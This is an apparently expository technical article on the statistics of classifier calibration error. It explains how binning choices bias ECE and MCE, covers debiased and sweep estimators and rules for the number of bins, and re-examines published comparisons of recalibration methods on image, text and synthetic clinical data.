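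σ = √(p(1 − p)/m) = √(p(1 − p)B/n).

Unless the bins are very small, the gap roughly follows a normal distribution. The absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero averages √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. ECE is the average of B such absolute gaps, so

expected ECE ≈ √(2p(1 − p)B/(πn)).

With 1,000 predictions, 15 bins and a confidence of 0.8, σ is 0.049, and a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of 0.039.

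The floor for MCE is higher because MCE is the largest of the 15 noisy gaps. The largest of 15 absolute values from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.05, so the expected MCE is 2.05 × 0.049, or about 0.10. Adding bins makes each gap noisier, which raises both floors, but the MCE floor rises faster because the maximum is also taken over more gaps. With 60 bins, the ECE floor doubles to 0.078, while the MCE floor rises to about 0.25.

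The floor also depends on the model's confidence. At a confidence of 0.95 instead of 0.8, the same formulas give about 0.021 for ECE and 0.055 for MCE. Two perfectly calibrated models tested on the same 1,000 cases can therefore differ by almost 0.02 in expected ECE, and the more confident one looks better.

For a real model, whose confidences vary, a short simulation gives the floor, which is the ECE and MCE expected from a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences. Each of a thousand runs keeps the model's confidences, draws every outcome at random with the stated probability, and computes ECE and MCE. Bröcker and Smith's consistency bars use the same idea for the individual points of a reliability diagram.

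More data lowers the measured error of a perfectly calibrated model only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the sample. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) proves that the expected value of this error never falls to zero if the bins keep narrowing while the number of predictions per bin stays bounded. The paper's version of the calibration error weights each bin by its width instead of its share of the predictions, which makes no difference when confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In that case, with ten predictions per bin, the root-mean-square gap settles at about 0.13 as the sample grows.

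### Ten simulated image classifiers

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, built simulations that resemble real neural networks. They started from the outputs of ten image classifiers: four trained on CIFAR-10, four on CIFAR-100 and two on ImageNet, which are photograph collections with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes. For each network they proceeded as follows:

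1. They fitted a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family on the range from 0 to 1, to the network's top-label confidences.
2. They fitted twelve candidate calibration curves to its right and wrong answers, and kept the one with the best score on a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters.
3. They computed the true calibration error from the fitted distribution and curve.
4. They drew 1,000 artificial test sets of a given size, measured the error on each, and subtracted the true error from the average.

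They measured the root-mean-square calibration error because it is more sensitive to very badly calibrated predictions. They also call this measure ECE, but their percentages are not directly comparable with an ECE based on absolute gaps.

On average, the measured error was too high or too low, depending on the sample size and the number of bins. The number of bins that gave the smallest bias grew with the sample size. The spread of the results across test sets hardly depended on the number of bins.

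In another set of simulations, Roelofs and colleagues controlled the true error by setting the accuracy at confidence c to c raised to a power d. With d = 1 the model is perfectly calibrated, and larger values make it increasingly overconfident. The bias was worst at d = 1 and generally shrank as the true error grew. With 200 predictions and equal-width bins, a measured error of 12 percent could come from a true error of 5 or 8 percent, depending on how the confidences were distributed. Even with 5,000 predictions, a perfectly calibrated model could have a measured error of 2 percent.

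A short calculation accounts for these numbers. A bin with m predictions has a weight of m/n, and chance adds p(1 − p)/m to its expected squared gap. It therefore adds p(1 − p)/n to the expected squared error, whatever its size. Adding up the occupied bins gives

expected (measured error)² ≈ (binned error without noise)² + (1/n) Σ p(1 − p).

If confidences are spread evenly over 15 bins, the sum is about 2.5. For a perfectly calibrated model and n = 5,000, the expected measured error is about √(2.5/5,000), or 2.2 percent. For n = 200, noise alone gives 11 percent, and a true error of 5 percent raises the total only to about 12 percent. Because the true error and the noise add as squares, noise matters most when the true error is small. At n = 5,000, a true error of 20 percent would give a measured error of about 20.1 percent.

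The same formula helps to explain why equal-mass bins had less bias than equal-width bins in these simulations. Most of the simulated networks' confidences are very high, so equal-mass bins are mostly near the top of the scale, where p(1 − p) is small (about 0.02 at a confidence of 0.98). Equal-width bins also cover the middle of the scale, where a bin with a single prediction at 0.5 adds 0.25/n, as much as about 13 full bins at 0.98. An earlier version of the paper reported that the bias of the equal-width measure grew with the sample size on the CIFAR-10 models. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that larger samples put a few predictions into lower bins that had been empty, and those bins give poor estimates.

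They also tested how often each measure could tell a miscalibrated model from a perfectly calibrated one, with the false alarm rate held at 5 percent. Detecting a true error of 2 percent took more than 10,000 predictions. With fewer than 500, the measures could reliably detect only errors above 10 percent. This is a problem for training methods that try to reduce calibration error on small batches. Roelofs and colleagues cite one that uses batches of 128 examples, and argue that batches much smaller than about a thousand are unsuitable. For 128 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 and 15 bins, the noise floor for ECE is about 0.11.

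To check how well these results carry over to real networks, Roelofs and colleagues compared the binned error of each real network with the average from its simulated counterpart. The two differed by 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points. The simulated values were higher for all the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models and lower for all the CIFAR-100 models. Roelofs and colleagues call the values relatively close, but these differences are as large as many of the biases they were studying. The direction of the bias and how it changes with sample size are therefore more trustworthy than its exact size for any particular network.

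All the fitted curves are smooth and rise steadily with confidence, so the simulations leave out miscalibration that alternates within a bin. In the simulations with powers of c, the curve never rises above the diagonal, so residuals of opposite sign rarely cancel. This makes overestimation of the true error more prominent than it would be for a model that is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

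### How binning can both underestimate and overestimate

These results don't contradict Kumar and colleagues' theorem that binning never overestimates the true error, because the theorem assumes unlimited data. In a finite sample, cancellation lowers the measured error and noise raises it.

Suppose a model's confidences are all close to 0.8, and every one of 15 equal-mass bins contains equal numbers of predictions with true gaps of +0.05 and −0.05. The true ECE is 0.05, but with unlimited data the two halves of each bin cancel and the binned ECE is zero. The expected measured ECE depends on the sample:

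| Predictions | Expected measured ECE | True ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.055 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.05 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.05 |

With 500 predictions the measured ECE is slightly too high, and with 1,000 it is too low. Somewhere between those sample sizes it is nearly right, but only because two errors offset each other. Collecting more data without adding bins makes the estimate worse.

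Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, analyze the two effects together. They prove that the expected ECE on a finite sample is at least as large as the binned ECE with unlimited data, because the average of an absolute value is never smaller than the absolute value of the average. The binned ECE with unlimited data is no larger than the true ECE, so the average measured ECE can be above or below the true ECE.

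### Subtracting the noise

One repair estimates the noise in each bin and subtracts it. Ferro and Fricker and, separately, Bröcker introduced this debiased estimator in meteorology in 2012, and Kumar and colleagues later analysed it for machine learning. It works on the squared calibration error:

1. Compute each bin's accuracy and its gap.
2. Square the gap.
3. Subtract accuracy × (1 − accuracy)/(m − 1), where m is the number of predictions in the bin.
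4. Average the results, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions.

The third step subtracts an estimate of the squared gap that chance alone would produce. This estimate is right on average if all the predictions in a bin share one confidence. In a small sample, accuracy × (1 − accuracy) tends to understate the variance of the outcomes, and dividing by m − 1 instead of m corrects this exactly.

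If a bin holds 50 predictions at 0.8 and 37 are right, its accuracy is 0.74, the gap is −0.06 and the squared gap is 0.0036. Subtracting the correction, which is 0.74 × 0.26/49 or 0.0039, leaves a contribution slightly below zero. With 500 predictions and the same accuracy, the correction would be only 0.0004 and the contribution would be 0.0032. The gap is the same in both bins, but in the smaller one it is no bigger than chance would produce.

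Kumar and colleagues showed how much less data the debiased estimator needs. To estimate a binned model's squared calibration error to within 50 percent, the ordinary estimator needs a sample proportional to B, the number of bins, while the debiased one needs a sample proportional to √B, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each bin adds an upward bias of order 1/n to the ordinary estimator, where n is the sample size, for a total of order B/n. Debiasing removes this bias, leaving random errors that partly cancel because they are positive in some bins and negative in others. The result requires that no bin be much emptier than the average.

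Kumar and colleagues also checked the estimator on real data with a known true error, by treating a finite dataset as the whole population. They recalibrated a network trained on CIFAR-10 and set aside 7,000 labelled images. They drew small samples from these images and compared each estimate with the error on the full set, repeating this 1,000 times. The debiased estimates were much closer, especially with small samples or many bins. This is good evidence that the method removes sampling noise, but it does not test whether the bins hide miscalibration, because the estimate and the target use the same bins.

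The debiased estimator does not correct for errors that cancel inside a bin. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that even with this kind of correction, the estimate for a miscalibrated model keeps some bias that depends on the number of bins. The estimate of the squared error can also be negative, as in the bin of 50. Calculating a root-mean-square error then usually requires replacing a negative total with zero, which brings back a little upward bias. Roelofs and colleagues point out that any estimator whose output is always positive is biased for a perfectly calibrated model.

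Ordinary ECE also has no equally well-founded correction, because the noise in an absolute gap depends on the unknown true gap. Kumar and colleagues propose a heuristic that worked well in their experiments, but leave open whether it has any guarantee.

### Adding bins until accuracy stops rising

Roelofs and colleagues propose a different fix, the monotonic sweep, which sets the number of bins from the data. It assumes that a model's true accuracy never falls as its confidence rises. If the measured accuracy in one bin is lower than in the bin below it, the method attributes the drop to noise from bins that have become too small.

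The procedure starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time. It stops when accuracy falls from one bin to the next, and computes the error with the previous number of bins. Suppose a model makes 600 predictions. With two bins the accuracies are 0.70 and 0.90, and with three they are 0.66, 0.80 and 0.94, so the procedure continues. With four they are 0.72, 0.68, 0.86 and 0.94. The second is lower than the first, so the procedure stops and uses three bins.

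In the simulations, both repairs had less bias than the ordinary binned error. In the 2022 paper, the debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated models and the sweep did better for miscalibrated ones. Results in an earlier version were more favourable to the sweep, whose mean absolute bias across models and sample sizes was about 0.35 percentage points, against 0.50 for the debiased estimator with 15 bins. For perfectly calibrated models, four bins or fewer gave the least bias, and the sweep did not reliably select so few. The choice of estimator also affected practical decisions, since the ordinary error and the sweep often favoured different recalibration methods.

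The sweep's main assumption is that the calibration curve rises with confidence. These simulations could not test it, because every curve in them does rise. Roelofs and colleagues argue that the assumption should hold for models trained by maximum likelihood, the usual method, and point out that many recalibration methods already rely on it. They also accept that it may fail when the data shift. Where the assumption holds, it can also guarantee an upper bound on the true ECE. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) derives such a bound for calibration curves whose total up-and-down movement is limited. A curve that only rises meets this condition, because it stays between 0 and 1 and so moves by at most 1 in total.

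A separate simulation in *MBCT* (2022) was less favourable to the sweep. The true error was 0.0868, and over 200 repetitions a measure introduced in the same paper came closer to it than either ECE or the sweep did. One simulated model is limited evidence for a ranking, particularly when the researchers proposed the winning measure themselves. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) nevertheless uses the sweep for all its calibration measurements.

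### How many bins a sample supports

Other researchers set the number of bins from the sample size alone. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of language models, uses equal-mass bins and sets their number by Sturges' rule for histograms, which adds 1 to the base-2 logarithm of the sample size and rounds up. With a minimum of five bins, this gives 11 bins for the study's 1,000 test questions. The study reports that other rules led to the same conclusions for samples of 500 or more.

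Futami and Fujisawa derive a rule from calibration error itself. If the calibration curve has a slope of at most L, they prove that with B equal-width bins the expected difference between measured and true ECE is at most

(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2/n).

The two terms trade off as in Hanada and Futami's bound, so the best number of bins B again grows with the cube root of n. For a curve no steeper than the diagonal (L = 1), the best B is about 2.3 times the cube root of n. The table compares this with Sturges' rule and with a fixed 15 bins. The brackets show the ECE noise floor for equal-mass bins at a confidence of 0.8.

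| Rule | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 15 bins | 15 (0.039) | 15 (0.012) | 15 (0.006) |
| Sturges' rule | 11 (0.033) | 15 (0.012) | 17 (0.006) |
| Smallest bound from Futami and Fujisawa | 23 (0.048) | 49 (0.022) | 83 (0.013) |

The cube-root rule reduces cancellation but allows more noise, because its bound must cover the worst curve that the assumption allows. If a model's gaps all have the same sign, they don't cancel in ECE, and fewer bins would work better. The rule is therefore a reasonable guide to how the number of bins should grow, but its constant depends on a slope that nobody knows for a real model.

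Even with the best number of bins, the upper bound on the error shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as much data. Futami and Fujisawa note that no estimator can improve on this rate if all one knows is that the curve's slope is limited. If the curve is smoother than that, other methods can use the smoothness to do better, but binning cannot.

A sample supports fewer bins when the model's probabilities are hidden. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) studies services that reveal only whether a prediction's confidence exceeds one chosen threshold. Each threshold needs its own part of the sample, which makes every bin noisier. In the paper's analysis, the best number of bins grows with the fifth root of the sample size instead of the cube root. Ignoring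 constant factors, that is about 6 bins instead of 22 for 10,000 predictions.

Far more bins can be useful when the aim is to detect miscalibration rather than measure its size. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, analyzes this for models that predict a full probability distribution for a continuous quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature. For each case, one computes the probability the model assigned to values no higher than the actual outcome. If the model is calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so equal-width bins should receive equal numbers of them. Kipnis uses the name ECE for the distance between the actual spread and an even one, so his figures don't apply directly to a classifier's bin gaps.

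Let ε be the smallest error of this kind that the test should detect, and let R be the acceptable total risk, meaning the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of a miss. Then the largest usable number of bins is

n²ε⁴/(8z²), rounded down,

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability R/2. Doubling the sample allows four times as many bins, while halving the error to be detected allows only a sixteenth as many. Earlier theory gave the rate at which the required sample grows but left out the constant, and without the constant nobody can turn the rate into an actual number of bins.

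Kipnis's example has 5,000 cases, and the miscalibration swings up and down 50 times across the scale, for a total error of 0.127. With R = 0.1, the formula gives 303 bins of about 16 cases each. With 50 bins, each would contain exactly one full swing, so the error would cancel completely. With 15 bins, the measured error would be only about 0.01. With many more than 303 bins, each would hold too few cases for the test to work reliably.

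A test can use so many bins because it combines weak evidence from all of them and doesn't need an accurate estimate for any single bin. For each bin, Kipnis's test squares the difference between the observed and expected counts, then subtracts the observed count, which on average equals the squared difference that chance produces. The debiased estimator uses the same kind of subtraction.

Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *TCE*, choose both the number of bins and their boundaries. They look for the bins that minimize the estimated error in the observed rates, within limits on how many predictions each bin may hold.

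### The bias of the maximum

No published simulation appears to have measured MCE's bias. Roelofs and colleagues mention MCE only as a related measure, and all their simulations use the root-mean-square error. The normal approximation behind the noise floor is a partial substitute, and it suggests that MCE's bias behaves differently from ECE's.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 and a true accuracy of 0.7, sorted into 15 equal-mass bins. The true ECE and the true MCE are both 0.10. The expected measured ECE is about 0.102, so it has almost no bias. But the expected measured MCE is about 0.20, twice the true value, because the 15 observed gaps scatter around −0.10 and MCE is the size of the largest one. With 10,000 predictions it would still be about 0.13. The bias becomes small only if one bin's true gap is so much larger than the others that noise cannot give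 another bin the largest observed gap. For example, a model with a true gap of 0.30 in one bin and none elsewhere would have an expected MCE close to 0.30.

Equal-width bins can make the problem much worse. If a bin contains only one prediction, at a confidence of 0.55, its gap is either +0.45 or −0.55, so the model's MCE is at least 0.45 even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

Neither method easily corrects the bias in MCE. The debiased estimator works for an average because the noise from each bin has a known effect on it. For a maximum, the amount to subtract depends on how many bins have true gaps close to the largest one, which we cannot determine from the data. The sweep could also set the number of bins for MCE, but Roelofs and colleagues did not test this, and taking the largest of several noisy gaps would still bias the result upward.

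## Where ECE and MCE disagree on the same trained models

Guo and colleagues published the best-known comparison of ECE and MCE on real models in 2017, in two tables covering 19 network-dataset pairs. They trained neural networks on image and text datasets, applied six recalibration methods to each network, and computed both errors on the same test sets with the same 15 equal-width bins. The networks are long out of date, but the tables are still useful because only the metric differs between them.

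Three of the six methods, histogram binning, isotonic regression and Bayesian binning into quantiles (BBQ), group predictions. Gupta and Ramdas analysed histogram binning. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, choosing the position and height of the steps together. BBQ, which Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht proposed in 2015, averages over many possible binnings. The other three change the network's raw scores before they become probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one fitted number, vector scaling fits a separate multiplier and offset for each class, and matrix scaling lets each new score depend on all the old ones.

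In three of the 19 pairs, the two metrics give strikingly different pictures:

| Test set and network | Recalibration | ECE | MCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | None | 4.60% | 33.78% |
| | BBQ | 0.54% | 72.64% |
| | Isotonic regression | 0.81% | 7.80% |
| SST Fine Grained, TreeLSTM | None | 6.71% | 27.85% |
| | Temperature scaling | 2.56% | 44.75% |
| | BBQ | 2.61% | 8.67% |
| SVHN, ResNet-152 | None | 0.44% | 19.36% |
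| | Vector scaling | 0.27% | 30.78% |

On CIFAR-10, BBQ has the best ECE of the six methods but the worst MCE. On SST Fine Grained, a set of film reviews with five grades of sentiment, temperature scaling cuts ECE by more than half but raises MCE by 17 percentage points. Temperature scaling never changes which class a network predicts, so the network classifies the same reviews correctly before and after. The whole rise in MCE therefore comes from the changed confidences and the resulting regrouping of reviews into bins.

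The same method has the lowest ECE and the lowest MCE in only five of the 19 pairs, and in one of those it ties for the lowest MCE. If the best method on each metric were picked independently at random from the six, the two would match in about three pairs. Temperature scaling has the lowest ECE in ten pairs but the lowest MCE in only four, including the tie. BBQ has the most erratic MCE results, with the best of the six methods in four pairs and the worst in another four.

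Counting winners, however, exaggerates the conflict. In eight of the 14 pairs where the winners differ, the best two methods on ECE are less than 0.1 percentage points apart, so which one wins on ECE is close to chance. The metrics agree much more often on whether recalibration helped. Matrix scaling failed to converge on the two ImageNet networks, which leaves 112 recalibrated results to compare with the original networks. ECE and MCE move in the same direction in 98 of them. Five of the 14 exceptions come from a single network, a small LeNet on CIFAR-10 whose MCE was only 8% before recalibration.

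The MCE table also seems to contain a mistake. Its two ImageNet rows, for different networks, have identical values for temperature scaling (12.29%) and for vector scaling (9.61%), although the ECEs differ. Two such matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, and the simplest explanation is a copying error. If one row is wrong, correcting it could raise the number of cases where the same method has both the lowest ECE and the lowest MCE from five to six at most.

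### What a nearly empty bin can do

Guo and colleagues warn beside their table that MCE seems very sensitive to the binning and suits small test sets less well. A bin of three predictions shows why. If a perfectly calibrated model makes all three at a confidence of 0.8, these are the possible results:

| Right answers | Probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.512 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 0.384 | −0.13 |
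| 1 | 0.096 | −0.47 |
| 0 | 0.008 | −0.80 |

The gap cannot be smaller than 0.13, and it averages 0.20. About one time in ten it is 0.47 or more, which is larger than the MCE of 0.4475 on the film reviews. At a confidence of 0.55, three predictions produce a gap at least as large as that MCE about one time in four.

The ECE and MCE together limit how many predictions the worst bin can hold, a number the published tables do not give. The worst bin adds its share of the predictions times its gap to the ECE, so that share cannot exceed ECE divided by MCE. For BBQ on CIFAR-10, the limit is 0.54/72.64, or 74 of the 10,000 test images. The bin could hold that many only if every other bin had a gap of zero, so the real number is probably much lower. A single wrong prediction at a confidence of 0.73, alone in its bin, would produce the gap, and a perfectly calibrated model gets 27% of such predictions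 wrong. A gap that large in a bin of 74 would be clear evidence of bad miscalibration, but it would affect fewer than 1% of the images.

For temperature scaling on the film reviews, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 126 of the 2,210 reviews in the bin with the largest gap. For the original SVHN network, the limit is about 590 of the 26,032 images. These limits are too loose to show whether the gaps are sampling noise. At a confidence of 0.5, a gap of 0.19 is about one standard deviation in a bin of seven examples and almost four in a bin of 100.

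SVHN is the largest test set in the comparison, so a large test set does not guarantee well-filled bins. Accuracy also matters, because a network that is right 98% of the time usually gives most of its answers a confidence close to 1, which leaves few for the lower bins. MCE is a little over twice ECE for the original networks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which get between 22% and 45% of the images wrong. It is six to eight times ECE for the four deeper networks on CIFAR-10, which get 6% to 7% wrong, and 44 times ECE on SVHN. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points to a histogram in the same 2017 paper in which the low-confidence bins hold very few samples and the lowest two hold none.

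The MCEs on CIFAR-100 are therefore easier to trust. Before recalibration, the ResNet-110 trained on this dataset has an ECE of 16.53% and an MCE of 35.5%, so its worst bin could hold almost half of the test images. Temperature scaling reduces the ECE to 1.26% and the MCE to 4.74%, and nothing in the two tables casts doubt on either improvement.

### The same network trained five times

A more recent study makes it possible to see how much each metric varies by accident. Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, trained a ResNet-101 from five random starting points on each of three image datasets, and reported the mean and standard deviation of both errors. These are their results for ordinary training, with ten bins:

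| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | MCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.8% | 3.26 ± 0.11% | 41.31 ± 18.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 7.38 ± 0.25% | 36.20 ± 3.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.0% | 26.56 ± 0.79% | 48.99 ± 2.05% |

The standard deviation of ECE is about 3% of its mean on every dataset. For MCE, it is 4% of the mean on CIFAR-100, 11% on CIFAR-10 and 46% on SVHN. MCE is almost as stable as ECE for the least accurate network (CIFAR-100) and far less stable for the most accurate one (SVHN), as expected if sparse bins cause the variation. Some of the variation must come from real differences between the trained networks, but those differences would have to affect MCE while barely changing ECE.

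This instability can hide whether a recalibration method works. With 15 bins on SVHN, matrix scaling reduces the mean ECE over five runs from 3.25% to 0.73%, a change many times larger than the variation between runs. Mean MCE falls from 44.57% to 30.16%, but its standard deviation after matrix scaling is 29.38 points. If the runs are treated as independent, the 14-point drop is slightly smaller than its standard error, so five runs are far too few to show an improvement in MCE.

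Kalampalikis and colleagues put ECE and MCE in an appendix and base their main comparison on accuracy and two scores that need no bins. The 2017 MCE table has only one run per network, so readers cannot tell from it alone which values would stay about the same if the networks were trained again.

### The case for the worst bin

MCE may be useful for decisions that depend on one part of the confidence scale. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk applications, where a user may want to minimize the worst error rather than the average one. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) likewise says it may matter to risk-averse users, because an average can hide large errors.

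*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) compares three kinds of hospital risk score. Sepsis and readmission scores trigger alerts, so the main danger is a missed case, and the most important measure is how often the model misses cases in each patient group. Intensive-care teams instead read the score for in-hospital death as a probability when they decide on closer monitoring or talk to a family about the aims of treatment. If that score is much too high for one patient group, it could contribute to doctors limiting those patients' care too early, even if it ranks patients correctly. For this use, the paper recommends ECE within each group, with MCE as a supplement.

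Roy and colleagues support the recommendation with an audit of synthetic patients. They used a program to generate 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases, then divided them by 15 characteristics, such as income, race and type of insurance, and by three combinations of these, which gave 78 groups per disease and 1,248 in all. With ten bins, the mean ECE is 0.069 and the mean MCE is 0.341, about five times as large. They conclude that the worst part of the scale is badly wrong even where the average looks acceptable.

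A ratio of five is weak evidence for that conclusion, because small groups produce it by chance. The median group has 308 test patients, and the smallest has 30. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model scores 308 patients, and its ten bins, from lowest risk to highest, hold 90, 70, 50, 35, 24, 16, 11, 7, 4 and 1 of them. The average predicted risk is then about 25%, which is within the range of the synthetic diseases. If outcomes are drawn at random from the predicted risks, the expected ECE is about 0.05 and the expected MCE is about 0.26, which is again a ratio of about five.

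The real spread of scores in the audit will differ from this invented one. The audit's average ECE and MCE are somewhat higher than the chance values, so some of the miscalibration is probably real, as expected when an audit deliberately plants errors in its data. But most of an MCE of 0.34 could be noise, and the ratio of MCE to ECE does not show that predictions in any one range of risk are worse calibrated than the rest.

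The audit's comparison of binning schemes is more convincing. Roy and colleagues computed the ECE of every group with equal-width and with equal-mass bins. The two schemes rank the groups almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The equal-mass values are slightly higher on average, at 0.076, and the most miscalibrated third of the characteristics is the same under both schemes. The correlation between ranking the characteristics by ECE and by MCE was only 0.65. Roy and colleagues take this as a sign that ECE alone can draw attention to the wrong characteristic. The correlation may also be low because MCE partly ranks the characteristics by group size, since those that split patients into many small groups have fewer patients in each bin.

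The audit compares the binning schemes only for ECE. Repeating the comparison for MCE would have been informative, because with ten equal-mass bins of about 31 patients each, the MCE expected by chance in the invented example falls from 0.26 to about 0.14. For its main fairness measure, the audit calculates the smallest difference that each group is large enough to reveal, but it doesn't do this for MCE, where the calculation is needed more.

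*KAISEN* is a student project whose three authors all list a high school as an affiliation. It states that results on synthetic data do not establish clinical validity, but its account of how hospitals use risk scores does not depend on the simulation. That account supports a narrower measure than MCE. Like the specialist in the example with two models, a doctor needs to know the calibration gap in the range of risk that prompts a decision, which may not be the largest gap.

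### The case for leaving it out

Several recent papers omit MCE. In *Socrates Loss*, Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026) propose training a classifier with an extra "unknown" class, and test the method on four image datasets. They report ECE and two variants of it, one with equal-mass bins and one that averages over the classes. They leave out MCE because bins with few samples can dominate it, although they accept that it has some use where the stakes are high.

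*h-calibration* (2025) gives two reasons for the same choice. MCE depends on a single bin, whose size is limited and variable, and it leaves out most of the predictions. The second reason is weaker, because a user who wants to know the worst error wants a measure that leaves out the smaller ones. That user would have no objection to MCE if the worst bin held 5,000 predictions.

The average calibration error (ACE), which the paper reports as an alternative, is also sensitive to sparse bins, though less so than MCE. ACE is the unweighted average of the absolute gaps over equal-width bins, so a bin with one prediction counts as much as a bin with 9,000. With 15 bins, the bin with the 72.64% gap for BBQ on CIFAR-10 would add 72.64/15, or 4.8 percentage points, to the ACE, whereas the whole ECE is 0.54%.

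The objection that MCE is noisy is valid for the way most papers compute it, with 10 or 15 equal-width bins and no report of how many predictions each bin holds. But if each bin holds enough predictions, the largest gap is a reasonable estimate of the worst calibration error at that level of detail.

### Requiring a minimum number of predictions per bin

The number of predictions needed depends on the size of the error that matters. For 15 equally filled bins at a confidence of 0.5, where outcomes vary most, the noise floor for MCE is about 0.19 with 30 predictions per bin, 0.10 with 100 and 0.05 with 400. At a confidence of 0.9, it is about 0.11, 0.06 and 0.03. Interpreting an MCE of 0.05 therefore requires several hundred predictions in every bin, and several thousand in total.

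Matsubara and colleagues set a minimum bin size. Their procedure sorts the cases by confidence, starts with very small groups, and merges neighbouring groups when the observed positive rate fails to rise from one to the next or when a group would otherwise be too small. In their experiments, every bin holds between a twentieth and a fifth of the test set, which gives 5 to 20 bins. The size limits sometimes force the method to accept a slight fall in the positive rate from one bin to the next. They use these bins for their own new measure rather than for MCE, but they also compute MCE with ordinary equal-width and equal-mass bins, which shows the effect of fuller bins.

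One test uses 6,000 simulated cases to compare a well-calibrated model with the same model after a change in the share of positive cases has left it clearly miscalibrated. With 50 equal-width bins, MCE is higher for the calibrated model (0.253) than for the miscalibrated one (0.243). With 50 equal-mass bins of 120 cases each, MCE is correctly lower for the calibrated model (0.119 against 0.183). ECE separates the two easily even with equal-width bins, at 0.027 for the calibrated model and 0.097 for the miscalibrated one.

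In another test, Matsubara and colleagues measured how well five image networks estimate the probability that a picture shows a dog, using 50,000 ImageNet pictures and ten bins:

| Network | ECE | MCE, equal-width bins | MCE, equal-mass bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0070 | 0.150 | 0.053 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.0042 | 0.237 | 0.035 |
| VGG19 | 0.0028 | 0.215 | 0.025 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0020 | 0.191 | 0.015 |
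| ResNet-152 | 0.0012 | 0.188 | 0.010 |

With equal-width bins, AlexNet has the worst ECE and the best MCE. With equal-mass bins of 5,000 images, the networks rank in the same order by MCE as by ECE.

The disagreement comes partly from noise and partly from fuller bins hiding real errors. Only one picture in eight shows a dog, so most of the equal-mass bins lie close to zero, and the doubtful pictures in the middle of the scale share a bin with easier ones. All five networks have an equal-width MCE between 0.15 and 0.24. With 50,000 pictures, the middle equal-width bins may well hold hundreds each, and gaps of that size would then be real. ResNet-152's worst bin could contain up to about 320 pictures, in which case chance would produce a gap of about 0.02.

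A minimum bin size therefore requires a rule for bins that fall below it. Merging them with their neighbours keeps every prediction but averages a local error with the calibration around it. Leaving them out keeps the other bins narrow but leaves the excluded predictions unmeasured, and these are often the uncertain ones. On CIFAR-10, a minimum of 100 would have removed BBQ's gap of 72.64% under either rule, because its bin held at most 74 images. That would be harmless if the gap came from one or two unlucky predictions, but if BBQ was wrong about all 74, it would hide the failure that MCE is meant to find. Readers would need the bin's count to know which had happened.

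## Whether the choice of bins changes which model wins

Changing the bins matters most when it changes which model someone would choose. If finer bins double the ECE of every candidate, the published values are too low, but the same model still wins. If they double only one candidate's ECE, anyone who relied on the original comparison may have picked the wrong model. Several research groups have tested this by recomputing calibration error on real models. Studies from 2019 to 2022 found that the winner often changed with the measure, while two checks from 2026 found stable rankings.

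### Eight recalibration methods and 32 measures

Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, made the broadest of the early comparisons. They took one image classifier, a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, recalibrated it with eight methods, and ranked the results by 32 measures of calibration error. The 32 measures are all the combinations of five two-way choices:

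- equal-width or equal-mass bins
- top-label confidence or the probabilities of all classes
- one calculation for all classes together or a separate one for each class
- all probabilities or only those above 0.01
- absolute or squared gaps

Ordinary ECE is one of the 32. Switching it from equal-width to equal-mass bins, with the other four choices unchanged, gives these two rankings:

| Place | Equal-width bins | Equal-mass bins |
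|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temperature scaling | Bootstrap histogram binning |
| 2 | Bootstrap histogram binning | Isotonic regression |
| 3 | Temperature scaling tuned on ECE | Neural network scaling |
| 4 | Matrix scaling | Matrix scaling |
| 5 | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
| 6 | Class-conditional histogram binning | Class-conditional histogram binning |
| 7 | Neural network scaling | Temperature scaling tuned on ECE |
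| 8 | Vector scaling | Vector scaling |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.31, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Temperature scaling comes first under only 4 of the 32 measures, and all four use equal-width bins and top-label confidence, with the classes taken together. Bootstrap histogram binning comes first under 10 of the 16 equal-mass measures and none of the equal-width ones.

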